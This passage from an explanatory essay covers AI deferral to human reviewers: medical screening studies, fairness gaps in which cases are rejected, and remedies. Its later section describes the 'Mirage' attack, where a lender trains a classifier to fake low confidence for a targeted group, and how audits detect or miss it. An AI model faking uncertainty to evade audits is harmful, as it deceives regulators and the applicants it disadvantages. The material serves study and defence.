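CoDoC also selects cases by confidence alone, so it deferred mammograms where the AI's score was a poor guide, whether or not they were rare. Its closest test on unfamiliar inputs was at a US screening centre whose patients weren't in the AI's training data. There the AI alone found 48.3% of cancers, a radiologist alone found 50.0%, and CoDoC found 56.9% with about the same rate of false alarms. The radiologists could also consult three-dimensional X-rays, so part of their contribution may have come from extra information. The test also differs from meeting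 a few rare patients in a familiar population, because the whole population was new to the AI and CoDoC had thousands of local cases from which to learn when to defer.

In a second application, CoDoC divided chest X-rays from Bangladesh between radiologists and five commercial AI systems that look for signs of tuberculosis. It improved on three of the systems but not on the two most accurate. The researchers then let the rule use up to ten separate score ranges and fitted it directly to the test data, which should make any rule look better than it is. The rule still made almost no difference for those two systems.

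So the radiologists could improve on the best two systems at hardly any level of confidence. This is strong evidence that people don't always do better on the cases a model finds uncertain. But radiologists could still be much better on a few unusual X-rays if those were spread over all levels of confidence, without being better on average at any level.

RSNA's *AI Hybrid Strategy Improves Mammogram Interpretation* (2025) describes a Dutch study from the same year that separated an AI's estimate of cancer risk from its certainty about that estimate. The researchers applied the method to 41,469 past mammograms. The AI decided the 38% it was certain about, and two radiologists read the rest. The rates of cancer detection and of recalls for further tests were almost the same as when two radiologists read everything.

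The AI's AUROC was 0.96 on the mammograms it was certain about and 0.87 on the others, so its certainty was informative. But the uncertain ones made up 62% of all examinations, so most of them can't have been rare. The AI was more often uncertain about younger women with dense breasts, whose tissue can also hide a tumour from a radiologist, so the uncertain cases look mainly ambiguous.

The strongest evidence comes from MASAI, a randomised trial of 105,934 women in Sweden. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026) reports that screening with AI found 80.5% of cancers, compared with 73.8% for the usual two radiologists, with the same rate of false alarms. Cancers that appeared between screenings were slightly less common with AI (1.55 versus 1.76 per 1,000 women), but the difference could be due to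 chance.

In the trial described in AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows*, an AI scored each mammogram from 1 to 10 for cancer risk. One radiologist read those scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. The second reader therefore went to high-risk cases, which were not necessarily rare or ambiguous. The radiologists also saw the AI's findings, so the trial shows that an accurate model can help people on ordinary cases, but it doesn't measure what people do when the model gives no answer.

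Beede and colleagues (2020), in *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics*, followed nurses in Thailand who photographed patients' eyes for an AI that looks for damage caused by diabetes. The system rejected about a fifth of the images as too poor to grade, often because the room was too bright. These patients didn't have rare eyes or necessarily a disease that was hard to diagnose, so a better photograph or an examination by a specialist would help them more than a second opinion on the same image. Beede and colleagues didn't compare the accuracy of people and the AI on the rejected images.

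### The missing comparison

None of these studies compares people with a model on cases chosen because the model had little relevant training data. ISIC comes closest, but the dermatologists were familiar with the diseases missing from its training data. N'gadi and colleagues' diatom images would suit such a comparison, because researchers can count the training images of each species, and a few species in the test set have none. Taxonomists who had no part in labelling the collection could identify the same images as the network, without seeing its answers.

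For each image, the researchers would record how many training examples of the species the network had and how often the taxonomist had encountered it. This would separate species that are rare only for the network from those that are rare for both. The researchers would also include images of species with many training examples, matched to the others by the network's confidence, to check whether people's advantage comes from rarity or just from low confidence. Some taxonomists would see no message, some would learn that the network had declined to answer, and some could request another view of the specimen.

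If the network classified 65% of the poorly supported images correctly and the taxonomists 75%, about 330 images would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference. A bank could run a similar test on loans it has already made by hiding the outcomes and asking officers to decide from the files. The officers couldn't telephone the applicants, so the test would leave out one of the main advantages people have.

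## Who is sent to manual review, and how rejection can be abused

Even if loan officers decide rejected cases more accurately than the classifier would, the applicants have to wait, and some groups may wait far more often than others. Suppose a bank's classifier rejects 5% of 10,000 applicants. One group makes up 90% of the applicants, and the classifier rejects 3% of them, or 270 people. It rejects 23% of the remaining applicants, or 230 people. The overall rate of 5% does not show that the smaller group, a tenth of the applicants, makes up 46% of the manual queue.

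### Why small groups fall in sparse regions

The smaller group is sent to manual review more often partly because the bank has fewer past loans to its members. Suppose the bank has 90,000 past loans to the larger group and 10,000 to the smaller one. Each group's loans are spread evenly over 1,000 combinations of features, and the two groups have no combinations in common. The larger group then has 90 past loans per combination and the smaller group has 10. If the support check requires at least 30 past loans with the same combination of features, the classifier decides every application from the larger group, and every application from the smaller group goes to manual review. Real groups overlap, so the difference is usually less extreme.

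O'Neill and Costello (2026), in *Towards Provably Fair Machine Learning*, counted how many people shared each exact combination of features in Adult, a set of census records used to predict income. Among non-white people, 37% had a combination shared by 25 people or fewer, compared with 9% of white people. A support check with its limit at 25 would therefore reject non-white people about four times as often as white people.

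O'Neill and Costello say that confidence thresholds also reject the smallest groups most often, because estimates based on few examples are less certain. That is true only if a classifier's confidence reflects how much data it has. The logistic classifier's 95% confidence for the retired applicant doesn't reflect this, so a confidence threshold can instead accept confident wrong answers about a small group.

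Rejection rates don't always differ much between groups. *Knowing When to Defer* (2025) reports on models that track school pupils' knowledge and reject about 20% of predictions. The rejection rate was between 19% and 22% for every gender, but it rose from 15–18% for younger pupils to 22–29% for older ones.

An uneven caseload may also worsen reviewers' decisions. Pesenti, Teso and colleagues (2026), in *Too Much of the Same*, found that common deferral methods can send people a disproportionate share of the rarer class. In their experiment with 226 participants, this kind of imbalance led to worse decisions. They studied imbalance between classes, such as "will default", so an imbalance between demographic groups might have a different effect.

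### Wider gaps among the people who get an answer

Rejection also changes the classifier's accuracy for the people it still classifies. Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2020), in *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*, tested this on five datasets in which a misleading clue points to the right answer for most examples but the wrong one for a small group.

| Dataset | Task | Misleading clue | Accuracy on the worst group as coverage falls |
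|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | Hair colour in photographs | Gender | Falls |
| Waterbirds | Waterbird or landbird | Background | Mixed |
| CheXpert-device | Fluid around the lung in X-rays | Support device, such as a chest drain | Mixed |
| CivilComments | Toxic comments | Mention of Christianity | Mixed |
| MultiNLI | Whether one sentence follows from another | Negation words | Rises slowly |

Average accuracy rose on all five datasets as coverage fell. The worst-served groups were often very small. CelebA had 1,387 blond men among 162,770 training examples, and Waterbirds had 56 waterbirds on land among 4,795. On MultiNLI, reducing coverage from 100% to 50% raised accuracy from 65% to 75% for the worst group and from 77% to 95% for the next worst, so the gap between them grew from 12 points to 20.

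Jones and colleagues explain these results with the margin, which is the classifier's confidence, counted as positive if its answer is right and negative if it is wrong. They put confidence on a scale where 0 is a 50% probability and 1 is about 88%. A threshold τ rejects every case with a margin between −τ and τ, so

accuracy = (share with margin ≥ τ) / (share with margin ≥ τ + share with margin ≤ −τ)

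The table below applies this formula to three invented groups whose margins follow bell curves with a standard deviation of 1. The threshold is 1.

| Average margin | Accuracy with no rejection | Accuracy with rejection | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 84% | 96% | 52% |
| 0.25 | 60% | 68% | 33% |
| −0.25 | 40% | 32% | 33% |

The second group gains less than the first and has more cases rejected. In the third group, wrong answers tend to have higher confidence scores than right ones, so the threshold removes 74% of the right answers but only 62% of the wrong ones. Jones and colleagues prove that for a broad family of symmetric distributions, including bell curves, raising the threshold improves a group's accuracy if it starts above 50% and reduces it if it starts below.

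They chose datasets on which models were already known to rely on misleading clues, so the results don't show how common the problem is. *FairlyUncertain* (2024), a benchmark of fairness methods, also found that abstaining reduced errors but didn't make predictions more balanced between demographic groups. On five of its six fairness measures, the best methods made a prediction for everyone.

### Remedies and their costs

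One remedy is to make the classifier equally accurate for every group before adding a threshold. Jones and colleagues did this with group DRO, a training method that minimises the loss of the group whose loss is currently highest. Rejection then improved accuracy for the worst group on all five datasets. The method requires a group label for each training example, and it can't make up for missing data. If the bank has lent to only three people like the retired applicant, the group's training loss depends on three outcomes.

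For numerical predictions, *Selective Regression Under Fairness Criteria* (2021) requires every group's error to fall as coverage falls. It proves that this happens when the features capture everything about group membership that bears on the outcome. In a sparse region, though, the bank has too few outcomes to check whether this condition holds. *Interpretable and Fair Mechanisms for Abstaining Classifiers* (2025) describes a similar approach for classifiers.

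Another remedy is to set a separate threshold for each group. *Classification with abstention but without disparities* (Schreuder and Chzhen, 2021) presents a method that lets the designer set each group's rejection rate. Among the applicants it classifies, the method also gives every group the same rate of positive predictions, such as "will repay". It can adjust an existing classifier using cases without known outcomes, but it requires data on each applicant's group.

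To give both groups a 5% rejection rate, the bank would decide 180 more cases from the smaller group automatically and send 180 more from the larger group to officers. Officers would still review 500 cases in total. But if the original rejections reflected a lack of data, this change moves officers away from the cases where the classifier is least reliable. Schreuder and Chzhen also warn that their method assumes people will decide the rejected cases accurately and fairly.

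A designer could instead change the confidence score. Sahoo, Puhan and Mahanta (2026), in *The Margin Knows the Background*, show that groups have equal coverage at every threshold only if the score is statistically independent of group membership. They also give a formula for how far a group's coverage falls short of the overall coverage, averaged over all thresholds:

average shortfall = (1 − π) · (1/2 − A)

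Here π is the group's share of all cases, and A is the chance that a random member has a higher score than a random non-member. For a group that makes up 10% of applicants and has A = 0.3, the average shortfall is 18 percentage points.

Adding random noise to the score also evens out coverage but makes the rejections less useful, so Sahoo and colleagues used a noisy score as a baseline. They tested three image models, with thresholds set so that each answered about 80% of cases. A common score is the gap between the two highest class scores. On Waterbirds, it left the worst-covered group 13 to 22 points below overall coverage. Using only the highest class score reduced this shortfall to between 4 and 6 points but raised the overall error rate by 1.5 to 2.3 points. On NICO++, which has photographs of objects in six settings, the same change raised the error rate in the worst setting by 5.4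 to 6.6 points. For one model, the change was no better than adding noise.

In conformal prediction, "equal coverage" means that the set of plausible labels contains the true one equally often in every group. Cresswell, Kumar and colleagues (*Conformal Prediction Sets Can Cause Disparate Impact*, 2024) gave people such sets as an aid in randomised trials. Equalising coverage made the benefits more unequal, because groups that are harder to classify then get larger sets, which help people less. With the bank's two classes, a larger set contains both labels, which means a rejection. Cresswell and colleagues recommend equal set sizes instead, which at the bank would mean roughly equal rejection rates, with the drawback just described.

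O'Neill and Costello's classifier avoids rejecting small groups for lack of data. It declines to predict only when there is enough evidence to rule out both answers, such as when half of 100 identical people have the outcome. For small groups, it makes predictions that are consistent with those for the broader groups they belong to. This can work well if the broader groups resemble the applicant. But the retired applicant belongs to two such groups, people with large savings, who mostly repaid, and people with small incomes, who mostly didn't, so the prediction for her would again depend on an assumption.

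Sargeant, Jorgensen and colleagues (2025), in *Unequal Uncertainty*, argue that an uncertainty threshold can amount to indirect discrimination under the UK's Equality Act 2010, even though the same threshold applies to everyone. The disadvantage is that manual review is slower and varies more from one officer to another. A lender could defend the threshold as a proportionate way to reduce errors, but it would need evidence that manual review does reduce them. It would also have to consider alternatives, such as recalibrating the model or setting a separate threshold for each group.

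Sargeant and colleagues prefer to show officers the uncertain prediction with a warning, because every applicant then goes through the same process. They accept that this might not improve decisions, and people in experiments by Bondi, Jabbour and their colleagues did worse when they saw wrong predictions.

### Uncertainty created on purpose

A lender could also use rejection to get rid of applicants it doesn't want, which *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (2025) calls strategic abstention. *Confidential Guardian* (Rabanser, Shamsabadi and colleagues, 2025) shows how a lender could train its classifier to give low-confidence predictions for a chosen group, then send the group's members to a slow and demanding review in the hope that they give up. Regulators would see few outright refusals, and the classifier's rejections would look like honest caution.

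Their attack, called Mirage, uses the ordinary training loss outside the chosen region. Inside it, training pushes the model towards these probabilities:

true class: ε + (1 − ε)/C
each other class: (1 − ε)/C

where C is the number of classes. With two classes and ε = 0.2, the targets are 60% and 40%. The correct class stays ahead, so the answers barely change, but a confidence threshold of 70% would now reject nearly everyone in the region.

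In one test on loan data, the region consisted of people under 35 with a credit score below 600 who wanted a home improvement loan, about 2% of the cases. Mirage lowered the model's confidence in this region, but its accuracy there stayed at about 94%, so an audit that checked only accuracy would not detect the change.

The attack does leave a trace, because predictions with about 60% confidence that are right 94% of the time are badly calibrated. Rabanser and colleagues propose an audit based on this. It uses a zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic method for proving a statement about secret data without revealing the data:

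1. The auditor supplies cases with known outcomes, and the lender commits to a particular model without disclosing it.
2. The lender runs the model on the cases and proves that the confidence scores really came from it.
3. The protocol sorts the predictions into bands of confidence and compares the average confidence in each band with the accuracy.
4. The auditor learns only whether the difference is below a set limit in every band.

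On the loan data, the attack raised the average calibration error from 0.009 to 0.029, and the error in the band it targeted was 0.11. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that an auditor might tolerate an average error of 0.01 to 0.03. This model would pass at the upper end of that range, so it is important to check each band separately. A failed audit doesn't prove dishonesty, since models are often miscalibrated by accident.

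The auditor's cases must also include enough people from the targeted region. When the researchers removed such cases, the attack became much harder to detect. A lender that targeted a sparse region would be especially hard to catch, because few outcomes exist there and even a model that hasn't been manipulated should have low confidence.

Computing time limits the audit to fairly small models. On a laptop, the proof took 0.42 seconds per case for the loan model, or about 70 minutes for 10,000 cases. For a model that predicts age from photographs of faces, it would take an estimated 333 seconds per case, or about 39 days for 10,000.

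The audit doesn't cover support checks. A lender that rejects people for having too few similar borrowers could target a group it doesn't want by choosing which features count toward similarity. It could do this even with a perfectly calibrated model, so an auditor would also have to examine the choice of features.

### Overloading the reviewers

Outsiders can abuse a reject option too, by submitting many unusual inputs that take up reviewers' time. Genuine applicants then wait longer, as they would after a sudden shift in the data. The usual defences are rate limits, which cap how many cases one source can submit, and prioritised queues, where reviewers start with the cases in which delay would do the most harm. Giving priority to applicants who look familiar would also keep out many fake cases, but it would put the retired applicant at the back of the queue.

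### When the wait is worth it

The rule for deferring a single case also applies to a group. Manual review of the group's rejected cases is worthwhile if the errors it prevents outweigh the burden of reviewing and waiting. If we assign a loss of 1 to a wrong decision, 0.1 to a review and 0.05 to the wait, the officers' error rate on those cases has to be at least 15 percentage points lower than the classifier's.

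Reviewing the 230 rejected members of the smaller group is worthwhile only if it prevents at least 35 errors. If the classifier would get 69 of these cases wrong and the officers get 39 wrong, review prevents 30 errors. The reviews cost the bank as much as 23 errors would, so a bank that counts only its own costs would review these cases. But waiting harms the applicants as much as another 11 or 12 errors would, so the reviews and the waiting together outweigh the benefit of preventing 30 errors.

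Whether manual review is worth the delay depends on the use. For someone who needs a loan by Friday, waiting may do as much harm as a wrong refusal, so a fast automatic answer may be better even if it is less reliable. For a biopsy that can safely wait a week, even a small gain in accuracy can justify a review.

To settle the question, the bank would have to measure, for each group, the rejection rate, the error rate of the withheld answers, the officers' error rate on the same cases, and the time to a decision. Distinguishing an error rate of 20% from one of 30% takes about 290 cases for each rate. The bank would also have to make some loans it would normally refuse, because otherwise it couldn't tell which refusals were mistakes.

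Applicants who withdraw while waiting for manual review should also be counted. The records don't show them as refusals or errors, but they leave without a loan, which is the result a dishonest lender would want.
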